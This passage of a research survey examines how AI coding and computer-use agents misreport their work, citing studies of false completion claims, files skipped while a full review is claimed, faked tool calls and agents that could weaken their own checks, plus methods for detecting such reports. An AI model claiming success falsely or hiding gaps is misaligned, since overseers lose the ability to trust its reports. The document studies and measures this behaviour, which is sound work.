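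Autopilot, too, could easily require each gate to fail before the work starts. This would catch a gate that always passes, such as a command that prints "hello.py", but not the gate for hellopy.py, because that gate fails in an empty folder and passes once the agent has built the wrong file.

The scripts were informative but far from perfect. In a subset of 38 runs, the script passed in 18 of the 20 that resolved the issue and in 5 of the 18 that didn't, so 5 of the 23 passes (22%) were misleading. The share would probably be higher in ordinary use, because more than half the runs in the subset resolved the issue, while PMCoder resolved 34.6% of the issues that had a script. At that rate, and with the same accuracy, about 37% of passes would come from runs that hadn't resolved the issue.

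With the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, PMCoder resolved an average of 167.3 of 500 issues over three rounds, compared with 142.3 for the same agent without a planner, memory or scripts. The 95% interval for the gain is 14.3 to 35.7 issues. This interval is more conservative than Deng's because Zhang and colleagues averaged each issue's repeats before resampling.

The scripts account for only part of the gain. In one round, PMCoder raised the number of resolved issues from 45 to 64 among the 185 that had a script, and from 94 to 106 among the 315 that didn't. If the planner and memory had helped with the same share of issues in both groups, about 7 of the 19 extra issues in the first group would be due to them and 12 to the scripts. This is a rough guess, because bugs that a short script can reproduce may differ from other bugs in ways that also affect how much the planner and memory help.

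### Following a plan and having the right one

Gates also make the executor follow the plan more closely, or at least finish the steps that have gates. Whether this is good depends on the plan. Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, with four models. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. In other runs, the researchers removed, added or reordered steps, repeated the plan as the agent worked, or gave it no plan.

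All four models resolved fewer issues without the standard plan. Repeating it every five steps improved results.

The link between following the plan and succeeding was weaker. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the standard plan significantly more closely than failed ones. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference was small enough to be chance. For GPT-5 mini, successful runs followed the plan less closely than failed ones, though that could be chance too. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. The runs that followed the plan most closely therefore included many of the hardest problems, which would make following the plan look harmful even if it helped.

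Without the plan, each model also resolved between 11 and 34 issues that it had failed with the plan, though many of these differences disappeared when the researchers allowed for random variation between runs. In the cases they read, the agent followed the instruction to reproduce the bug but wrote an incorrect test, then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test and never succeeded. The test was like an over-strict gate, except that the agent wrote it during the run. Without the instruction, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, although it may also have remembered the answer from its training data.

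Liu and colleagues also report that an incomplete plan hurt results more than having no plan. This finding is less certain for DeepSeek-R1, whose results fell furthest. When the plan left out the reproduction step, that model made badly formatted tool calls in 349 cases, and many of its runs ended early. Because the model was failing to operate the software, these results are weak evidence of how the missing step affected the repair.

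None of this measures plan coverage, because the standard plan is a general routine that contains no file names or requirements from the request. The authors conclude that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial", which seems right even for a routine that suits most bugs.

Plans that a model writes for a particular task raise the same problem. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan, then gave it to an ordinary ReAct agent that was free to ignore it. On SWE-bench Verified, the agents carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order in only 12.1% to 25.4% of runs, depending on the model. (The abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three benchmarks together, but the detailed results go lower.) The agents followed longer plans less often, keeping to 13–26% of those with four or five steps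 and 4–16% of those with six or seven.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as carrying out a step. Oota and colleagues used a program to match steps with actions and compared its results with the judgments of two people on 100 runs from a simulated household. Agreement was low, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The two people agreed with each other about as poorly, at 0.35. Liu and colleagues reached 0.99 on the much easier question of which phase a single action belongs to. People seem to judge what an agent is doing at a given moment far more reliably than whether it has followed a detailed plan.

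Oota and colleagues also tested executors whose software enforces the structure of the plan. On SWE-bench Verified with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of these solved 44.2% of tasks, compared with 36.0% for the agent that could ignore its plan and 38.4% for an agent without a plan. The best enforced executor also beat both alternatives with the other two models, so enforcement can help when the plans are reasonable.

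A model's rating of the plan did little to predict success. On the household tasks, the correlation between judged plan quality and success was never stronger than 0.181, so the rating explained at most about 3% of the variation. Most plans scored high on the 0 to 3 scale, which makes a strong correlation less likely. The judge rated whether a plan suited the goal and the environment, which is a looser standard than whether it covered every requirement.

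If executors often depart from their plans, some will presumably avoid a plan defect by accident or because they have reread the request. Gates that enforce the defective plan would then reject correct work, so the executor needs a way to flag the conflict and have the gate corrected. Someone other than the executor should approve the correction, because an agent that can rewrite its own gates can also weaken them.

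## How often completion reports are wrong, and whether the agent knows

Whether or not a system enforces its gates, a run usually ends with a completion report. Many of these reports mix true and false statements. In the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, false claims often appeared alongside real edits and real test runs. A reader therefore has to check each claim rather than accept or reject the whole report.

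### Checking one claim at a time

A reader can check each claim against the agent's record (its commands, the files it read and the results), which may support the claim, contradict it or leave it open. The reader can also check whether the claim is about the plan or the request. Suppose the agent that built hellopy.py from a plan with no test had reported the five things below.

| Claim | What the record shows | What the claim concerns |
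|---|---|---|
| "I created hellopy.py." | Supports it | The plan, since the request names hello.py |
| "All three checks passed." | Supports it | The plan, which defines the checks |
| "I ran the unit test." | Contradicts it, because the log contains no test run | The request, since the plan has no test |
| "It works on Windows too." | Leaves it open, because the agent ran the program only on Linux | Neither |
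| "The job is done." | Supports it for the steps in the plan | True of the plan, false of the request |

A reader can refute the claim about the unit test from the log alone. The last claim is a false report of success that the agent believes, and a reader can detect the error only by checking the claim against the request.

If a complete log shows no test run, the claim "I ran the tests" is false, but the tests might still pass. Yang and colleagues counted a claim as unfaithful only if it conflicted with the records or went beyond them, so a missing test was not enough on its own.

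The method also depends on a log that the agent can't write to. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite its finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues drew two collections from SWE-chat, one to measure how common false claims are and the other to classify them.

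Researchers picked 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that had one. After they removed reports that were out of scope or unclear, 435 remained. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and a second verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

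With a sample of this size, random variation alone gives a range of about 33% to 42%. The researchers left some claims unresolved because the records were incomplete, but kept the reports containing those claims in the total, so the true share in the sample could be higher. The sessions come from public projects whose developers chose to publish their logs, and it isn't clear whether private company code would give a similar result.

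The 37.24% is not a failure rate for jobs. A report with one wrong number counts as unfaithful even if the software works perfectly.

The second collection contains only claims that the agent corrected, or admitted were wrong, after a user challenged them. Yang and colleagues could determine what was wrong with 339 of them and sorted these into eleven subtypes in four categories.

| Category | What was wrong | Claims |
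|---|---|---|
| Overstated success (235 claims) | Part of the required work was missing or still faulty | 110 |
| | The code failed under a condition that the claim covered | 71 |
| | The agent treated an edit or a limited check as proof that a feature worked | 56 |
| Misreported observations (45) | The result of a check | 21 |
| | Which actions the agent took, or when | 13 |
| | A number | 11 |
| Faulty explanations (42) | An unproven cause presented as established | 25 |
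| | A wrong rule about how a tool or program behaves | 17 |
| Misattributed evidence (28) | Work credited to the wrong feature or component | 13 |
| | Work credited to the wrong version | 12 |
| | Information credited to the wrong source | 3 |

Some claims belong to more than one group, so the counts add up to more than 339. Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the claims. In one such case, an agent replaced a text box with a dropdown in one form, the project built without errors, and the agent reported that all changes were in place. But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. In another, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 to 20,000 results and told the user to search again to see everything, but the page's own code still requested 100.

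In one example of checking the wrong version, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production. The health check did run, but it tested an older version because the server had not yet started the new one.

The 69.3% probably doesn't apply to ordinary reports. A user who clicks on a broken feature will notice it at once, whereas few users would investigate a plausible but wrong explanation of a bug. The collection therefore over-represents errors that are easy to notice.

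After a user objected in these cases, dealing with the problem took a further 4.3 user turns on average, with a median of 3, and the agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes responding and running commands. The 12.7 minutes exclude the time between the agent's replies and the user's next message. They include finishing or repairing the work, which would have been necessary after an honest report too, so the false claim accounts for only part of the effort.

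Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. Yang and colleagues did not match the two groups for whether the software worked, so some of that difference must be due to software that didn't work.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in a report. It splits the report into claims, compares each with the record of the session up to that point, and returns a judgment with supporting evidence. The categories in the table guide its search. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same report and record and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

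They ran both on 419 of the 435 reports and scored 2,356 claims from 409 of them. The main measure is macro-F1. For one class of claims, with precision P (the share of flagged claims that belong to the class) and recall R (the share of the class that the detector flags),

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was 93.06% and the baseline's was 80.42%. The 95% interval for the difference is 9.7 to 15.5 percentage points.

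Faithful claims are common and easy to recognise, so the average obscures the more useful result. The published percentages are precise enough to work out the underlying counts.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found (of 484) | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms (among 1,872 faithful claims) | 42 | 78 |

About 21% of the individual claims were unfaithful, while 37% of reports contained at least one unfaithful claim. These claims were concentrated in a few reports. Reports with one or two account for at most 148 of the 484, which leaves at least 336 for the 57 reports with three or more, or about six each. A reader who finds two unfaithful claims in a report therefore has reason to check the rest of it more closely.

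FaithDetector would be useful for choosing which claims to check by hand. In one case, it flagged an agent's claim of "infinite scroll" for a list that needed a click on a "Load more" button, an error the baseline missed. In another case, it was too strict. An agent reported that an installation command had created a certain file, which that command normally does, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed the file existed.

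Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own evaluation labels may share errors with the detector. The baseline also had no fixed list of claims to judge, and they counted every claim it didn't mention as accepted. Part of FaithDetector's advantage may therefore come from going through the report claim by claim, and the comparison can't show how much the categories helped.

This kind of detector could also flag a wrong file name that came from a plan, but only if the session includes the original request.

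### What reports leave out

A report can also mislead by omission. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared 5,115 reports from SWE-chat with the logs of the same sessions and found that the average report referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of the omission is ordinary summarising. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Few people want a list of every file the agent opened.

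The omissions matter more if the report is the reader's only source. When a model had to list the kinds of actions in a session from the report alone, its F1 score averaged 0.202. In sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions, so how much a report omits is not a useful warning sign either.

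Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether agents describe what they did or what they had planned to do. They converted the plan P, the log L and the report R into sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and executing. For any two sequences, let LCS be the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order. Their index is

D = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|,

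where |R| is the number of steps in the report. For example, suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but it stops after the edit. Its report mentions the edit and the test. Both of those steps are in the plan and only one is in the log, so D = 1 − ½ = ½. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median of D was zero, so reports were not generally biased towards the plan. But D rose as the agent departed further from its plan, with a correlation of 0.548. The authors conclude that reports shift back towards the plan when the agent has abandoned it.

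That conclusion is weaker than the correlation suggests, because the formula produces some of the pattern by itself. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the whole plan is contained in the log. Any steps that the report shares with the plan are then in the log as well, so D can't be positive. More generally, if d is the share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in order, then

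D ≤ d × |P| / |R|.

The highest possible value of D therefore rises with d, even if the agent ignores the plan when it writes the report. The authors adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, but this doesn't remove the effect. They could test for it by pairing each plan and log with a report from another session and measuring how much of the correlation remains.

Their paper also reports that a model judged 35.3% of the claims in the reports to be unsupported by the log. When the researchers checked 99 of its judgments by hand, agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.185. They draw no conclusions from the 35.3% figure. When the model erred, it was usually in the agent's favour. The claims that people rejected after reading the log included "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had only searched the test files and had not run them.

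### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues tested omissions and false claims under controlled conditions. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks that require an agent to review a set of files: planning work for a software team, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing security, reviewing infrastructure settings and deciding whether a payment service is ready for release. The files for each task fit within every model's context window, so no agent had to skip any for lack of space. The prompt also asked the agent to explain what its review had covered.

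The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as read if the agent or one of its subagents received at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%).

In 409 of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in the remaining 152 it admitted the gap. Smyth and colleagues classify the first two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, as misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

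The ranking of models changes if only explicit false claims count. Grok-4.6 made such a claim in 9.8% of its incomplete runs but failed to mention the gap in 65.9%. In its own incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed a complete review.

Each task contained one to four planted defects, and agents missed more of them when they left files unopened. Runs with an explicit false claim missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but their users knew that someone still had to look at the other files.

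These rates shouldn't be applied to coding jobs in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also used only five tasks, which is very few no matter how many times each model attempts them.

When an agent claims to have read every file, software could check the claim against the agent's log and correct the report. The same check wouldn't catch a false success that the agent believes, as in the hello.py case. A better plan could fix the wrong file name in that case, but it wouldn't stop an agent from claiming to have read a file it had skipped.

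### An agent that never declared failure

Computer-use agents operate ordinary desktop programs through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested one on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of such work. Their system has a gate that checks whether a task is possible, a planner, and an executor that can end a run by declaring either success or failure. All three use the model qwen3.7-plus. (Advani made a similar comparison of claims and outcomes in two other benchmarks, tau2-bench and AppWorld.)

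The system fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. The executor claimed success in 64 of the failures. Six others ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the last one. The executor never declared failure in roughly 9,100 model calls.

The gate did better, rejecting 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. An agent built on this model can evidently report that a task can't be done when it has nothing else to do. This may be a reason to have a separate component make this decision, although judging a task in advance is different from recognising failure after dozens of steps.

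Of the executor's 331 claims of success, 267 were true, a precision of 80.7%. The overall success rate was 80.3%, so the claims would have been almost as accurate if the system had reported success after every run without checking the screen.

For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent, the precision was only 44.9%. But that agent solved 32.1% of the tasks, so its claim of success raised the chance that the work was right by about 13 percentage points. Its claims were wrong more often than the stronger agent's, but they were more informative. Precision alone doesn't measure how informative a claim is, because it rises with the agent's ability even when the agent reports no more carefully.

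There were also 23 successful runs without a claim of success. Up to 20 of these may be impossible tasks that the gate correctly refused, rather than underclaims.

### Evidence that the agent had failed

These studies can show whether evidence against a claim was available to an agent when it wrote its report, but none of them can establish what the agent believed.

In some of Kumar and colleagues' runs, the agent's own reasoning contained evidence that its completion report was wrong. One executor wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then declared it done. The researchers searched all the runs for phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles" and found at least one in 59 of the 71 failures. Failed runs averaged 25.6 such phrases and successful runs 3.5. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long, but after adjusting for length, the phrases were still about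 three times as common in them.

However, 131 of the 290 successful runs also contained such a phrase. An agent that writes "this isn't working" may well solve the problem later. The phrases show that the agent met difficulties. If it then falsely claims success, it may have ignored them or wrongly thought it had overcome them. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

With subagents, the evidence may never reach the agent that writes the report. In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required half the agents to delegate and forbade the other half from delegating. Delegation made reviews more complete, but when delegating agents still left a review incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap. If a subagent skips a file and returns a confident summary, the main agent may pass on the mistake. According to Smyth and colleagues,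 Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can repeat a subagent's claims to the user without verifying them.

That acknowledgement comes from a system card, an AI company's account of its tests of a new model. System cards now directly cover how models report their work. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

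Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in one of Anthropic's tests, where it had to summarise a prepared record of coding work that contained failures a user would probably miss, such as a failed test or a missing feature. It left them undisclosed in only 3.7% of cases. Claude Opus 5's 59.0% on OverclaimBench is consistent with this, even apart from the change of model. A failed test leaves an error message in the record, but an unread file leaves nothing, so to notice it the agent has to compare what it has read with the list of what it was supposed to read. Agents may be fairly good at reporting errors they have seen and still poor at noticing what they haven't done, though nobody has yet tested both on the same model and task.

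Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible. If a grader sees only the final message, a model can earn a reward for appearing to finish. Another possibility is that the training tasks were easy enough that models always did what they reported, so training never distinguished completing a task from claiming to have completed it. The study did not test either explanation.

The first has some support. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by rewarding the model for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. Without results for the same models trained without this remedy, we can't tell whether it failed. But a model that admits when a task is impossible may still not admit that it skipped part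 of a possible one.

Blatant cases seem to be much rarer than ordinary overstatement. A model judge found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions, many of them from SWE-chat. To count as severe, a false claim had to be flagrant, such as an invented test result, or have serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. The judge was instructed to exclude cases where the agent had some real basis for believing its false claim. That would normally exclude sincere but false reports of success, so the 2% figure doesn't measure how common those are.

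### Competent work on the wrong problem

The evidence that comes closest to showing a sincere false success is from Turing, a company that sells data for training and evaluating agents. *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Park, 2026) describes how agents failed on 45 hard command-line tasks from Turing. The company ran ten combinations of model and software eight times on each task and classified 2,980 failures, after excluding those caused by the test equipment.

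The agent produced no usable result in only 1.8% of the failures. In the rest, it delivered something that worked to some extent but had the wrong content. Park attributes most of the failures to scope errors, in which the agent applied a sensible method to the wrong records, overlooked a second source of data or misread a rule.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Claimed success after a passing check |
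|---|---|---|
| Misread the problem | 38.4% | 65% |
| Left out a stated requirement | 28.8% | 60% |
| Missed a required number | 22.1% | 77% |
| Broke when operations overlapped or repeated | 9.0% | 67% |
| Delivered no usable result | 1.8% | 0% |

In one task, an agent had to write a program whose output did not depend on how the work was divided. The agent ran it 100 times, got identical results and reported success. But it had divided the work the same way every time, so the 100 runs could not have revealed the fault.

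Overall, in 65.4% of failures, the agent claimed success after its own checks had passed. Agents checked their work about equally often in successful runs (76.4%) and failed ones (76.8%), so whether an agent had checked did not help predict the result. Agents expressed explicit doubts in 7.1% of successful runs and only 3.7% of failed ones, so doubts were no better as a warning.

Park attributes these errors to a misreading of the task that affects both the solution and the check. A wrong file name in a plan similarly affects both the work and its gates. But these agents could read the task directly, and Park doesn't trace any of the errors to a separate planning step. For the missed numbers, the task stated the required threshold, and the agent never calculated whether it had met it. A planner could cause the same failure by leaving the threshold out of the plan, but the remedy would be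 different.

Turing has a commercial interest in showing that agents need better training data, and Park gives no measure of how reliably the company classified the failures. The tasks are also among Turing's hardest, chosen to produce a high failure rate. The examples make the mechanism convincing, but the percentages need independent confirmation.

### Why the rates differ

Published rates run from about 2% to 90%, mostly because they measure different things. Even one set of results can give very different rates. Kumar and colleagues' 64 false claims of success are 90% of the failures, 19% of the claims of success and 18% of all runs. Someone deciding whether to trust a "done" needs the 19%. The 90% is more useful for estimating what share of failures would go unnoticed if nobody checked.

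| Source | What the rate counts | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37% | 435 reports |
| Yang and colleagues | Unfaithful claims | 21% | 2,356 claims in 409 of those reports |
| Yang and colleagues | Overstated success | 69% | 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading accounts of a review | 80% | 774 incomplete runs |
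| Smyth and colleagues | The same misleading accounts | 55% | All 1,140 runs |
| Kumar and colleagues | False claims of success | 90% | 71 failures |
| Kumar and colleagues | The same false claims | 19% | 331 claims of success |
| Park | Claims of success after a passing check | 65% | 2,980 failures |
| Model judge's review of sessions | Severe misrepresentation | About 2% | 8,600 sessions |

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour, according to Smyth and colleagues. That percentage is a share of the episodes, not of the sessions.

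Averaging these rates would make no sense. The figures of 37% of reports and 21% of claims are the best guides for ordinary coding work because they come from a random sample of real sessions, but they don't show how often the whole job failed.

None of the rates isolates errors that an agent inherited from a plan. Yang and colleagues' largest group, missing or faulty parts of the required work, could include some of these errors. If a plan left out the page's other controls, an agent could follow it exactly and report that everything was in place. But the researchers classified each claim by what was wrong with it and did not trace where the error came from.

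Kumar and colleagues came closest, with a document-editing task in which the executor correctly carried out a plan that contained wrong assumptions about the required style. The result would have scored 0.29 out of 1, whereas the same executor scored 0.99 when given the right content. Its behaviour was indistinguishable in the two runs, so their monitoring system, which checks for signs of trouble such as repeated actions, could not have detected the error.

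They also reran 70 of the failed tasks with a stronger planner, Claude Opus 5, and the same executor, and 23 succeeded. Defective plans may have caused fewer than a third of the failures, because the researchers say that 13 such changes would be consistent with ordinary variation between runs. A stronger planner can also help by suggesting a better method, even if the first plan kept every requirement.

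To measure what share of false successes inherit their error from the plan, researchers would need cases for which the request, the plan, the log and the report all survive. They could then check whether the error was already in the plan before the agent changed any files. SWE-chat has much of this material, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report. It mainly lacks an independent test of whether the finished software met the request.

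## Using model judges and trained detectors to find false success

A team that runs thousands of jobs can't check every report by hand, so it needs software to pick out the suspicious ones. Model judges, which Deng used to audit plans, can also read material from a finished run and answer questions about it, such as whether the agent completed the task. A *trained detector* is usually a much smaller program that learns from labelled runs which words or actions tend to go with false success.

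### What a judge can decide from each input

A judge can't find an error if its input contains no evidence of it. That input may include the request, the report, the patch (the code change the agent submits) and the trajectory (the full record of the run). For the hello.py job, what the judge could determine would depend on which of these it received.

| Input | What the judge can decide | What it can't decide |
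|---|---|---|
| Report | Whether the agent claims success or admits a gap | Whether the claims are true |
| Request and report | Whether the report mentions hello.py and its test | Whether either file exists |
| Report and trajectory | Whether the log supports each claim | Whether hellopy.py was the right file |
| Request and patch | Whether the code seems to meet the request | How the code behaves when it runs |
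| Request, report and trajectory | Whether the log supports the claims and the work matches the request | Anything the log didn't record |

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much the judge's input matters. A scripted agent handled simulated refund requests correctly, and software inserted one fault into each copy of its runs. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the agent's reply was the same as in the correct run. For example, the agent issued a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible, then sent the usual confirmation.

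A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these 200 runs, depending on the type of fault. But it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the text it received for them was the same. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the share of matching correct runs a judge flags from the share of faulty runs it flags. Here the difference was zero, which means the judge detected none of the faults.

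When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones. It was much worse at checking the reply. In another 50 runs, the reply contained one of four invented statements, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the log. The judge flagged one of these statements all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 cases. This was a small model on one simulated help desk, so the rates won't carry over. Still, the results suggest that a judge that reads the whole log may not compare the reply with it unless its instructions require that, as FaithDetector's do.

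Patches are also hard to judge by reading. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave three models a bug report and a patch, with no way to run the code. The patches came from 35 configurations of one coding agent, and the projects' tests had already shown which patches failed. For a typical configuration, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the failed patches, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66%. They also rejected 10% to 22% of the patches that passed.

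Some of the failed patches that the judges accepted may have been good. Another model, which was given the maintainers' fix, disagreed with the test result for 23% of a sample of failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. That model can also be wrong, but this benchmark is known to have overly strict tests.

The judges also did worse with stronger agents. On the same issues, they accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the configurations 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. A patch judge may therefore become less useful when a team switches to a stronger agent.

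The accuracy of model judges varies widely with the task. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, a 2026 benchmark of operating-system crashes, a judge agreed about 90% of the time with people who compared agents' patches for 79 bugs with the developers' fixes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that judges often rejected correct code on small programming problems, and that more elaborate prompts made this worse.

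### Measuring how well a score ranks runs

A judge or detector can give each run a score, and the team then decides how high a score must be before someone looks at the run. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank runs without fixing that threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. If s_F and s_T are the two scores,

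AUROC = P(s_F > s_T) + ½ P(s_F = s_T).

Suppose three false successes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two true successes score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a false success with a true one. The false success scores higher in every pair except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5. Identical scores for every run give exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. A value below 0.5 means that true successes tend to score as more suspicious than false ones.

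AUROC doesn't depend on how common false success is, so a team also needs to know the precision and recall at its chosen threshold.

### Advani's two sets of runs

The largest study of using judges and detectors to find false success is Advani's, from June 2026. Its main data set contains 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, in which agents help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. After each conversation, a program compares the final state of the system with the state the task required. By this measure, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

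Advani looked for false successes among the failures by searching the agent's last message for fixed phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of completion, and phrases such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. A message with both kinds or neither counted as ambiguous.

| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
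|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% (616 runs) | 44% (753) | 21% (361) |

A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the 200 labels checked. The check left out the ambiguous runs, so false successes could make up from about 36% to 56% of failures, even if all the other labels are correct. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

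These are shares of failures. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, the 616 false successes would be about 7% of all such claims.

The telecom figure may be lower because these tasks include fixing a customer's device, and the simulated customer can check whether the fix worked. An agent presumably finds it harder to finish with a false claim if the customer can reply that the phone still has no signal. But there is only one domain of this kind, and Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis. The phrase list may also contribute, since it includes many words for refunds, orders and bookings but would miss a message such as "your data should work now". The list can't explain the whole difference, because even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share would be only about 21%.

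The second data set comes from AppWorld, where coding agents handle tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. At the end of each task, the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani didn't need to interpret the agent's wording. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, all several generations old.

Advani kept only the two agent designs that ever wrote "fail", and only the failed runs in which the agent wrote a status. Of these 1,879 runs, 1,425 (75.8%) were false successes and 454 were honest failures. An appendix shows that the two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, so 589 of their success claims were true and about 71% were false. The tau2-bench rate comes from customer service and Advani's rates come from old models, so none of them is a good estimate for current coding agents.

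### Judges of customer-service runs

Advani tested five judge models on about 300 of the tau2-bench runs, prompting them for a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level. Some prompts included a checklist or instructions for a step-by-step review, and others left out some or all of the agent's messages.

The highest AUROC of any model and prompt combination for separating false successes from true ones was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it didn't see the agent's last message. GPT-4o ranged from 0.458 to 0.545. With only about 100 runs in each group, these figures have a margin of error of roughly 0.08 by a standard approximation, so most of the differences between prompts could be chance.

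Advani also argues that the judges had enough information but failed to use it. When Sonnet received the full task specification, including the expected actions, it scored 0.632, slightly below its best result. However, that best result came from a prompt without the last message, while the prompt with the specification included it. With the message but no specification, Sonnet scored 0.576, so the specification may have helped a little.

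More recent judges may also do better. On the predecessor of tau2-bench, Li found that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 28% of failed conversations and rejected 25% of successful ones. Those yes-or-no verdicts alone correspond to an AUROC of about 0.74. Comparing this with 0.65 isn't fair, because the failures included honest ones, which are easier to spot. But the result is a reason not to treat 0.65 as a limit for all judges.

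In the same test, GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of the successful conversations, partly because of a rule in the company policy against agents using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. The judge's prompt required compliance with the policy, but the benchmark checked only the database. A judge can look inaccurate because its prompt sets a different standard from the one used to score it.

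### Why the AppWorld result says little about judges

On AppWorld, the best judge reached only 0.537, which Advani presents as a second failure. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the test set contained 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no true successes. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was "no" all 200 times.

A perfect judge would answer "no" with full confidence every time, so every run would have the same score. All 10,000 pairs would be ties, and

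AUROC = 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5.

A judge that wrongly answered "yes" every time, with the same confidence, would also get 0.5. The measure can't distinguish the two.

Values below 0.5 are also hard to interpret. Sonnet's score fell to 0.274 when its prompt included the task and a checklist, which means it was usually more certain about the honest failures, perhaps because those agents had visibly struggled. It could still have judged every run correctly.

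The detector's score of 0.95 on AppWorld has the same problem. It learned to separate false successes from honest failures using only the sequence of calls the agent made to the apps. Since all these runs had failed, it was predicting whether the agent wrote "success" or "fail", which anyone can read in the database. A useful test would include the 589 true successes and measure how well the detector identifies the false ones among all 2,014 "success" entries.

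### Detectors trained on wording

The tau2-bench detectors had the useful task of separating false successes from true ones. The simplest kind uses TF-IDF, which lists the words and word pairs in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. A standard statistical model then learns which of them predict false success. Important ones included "successfully", "refund of" and "I cannot".

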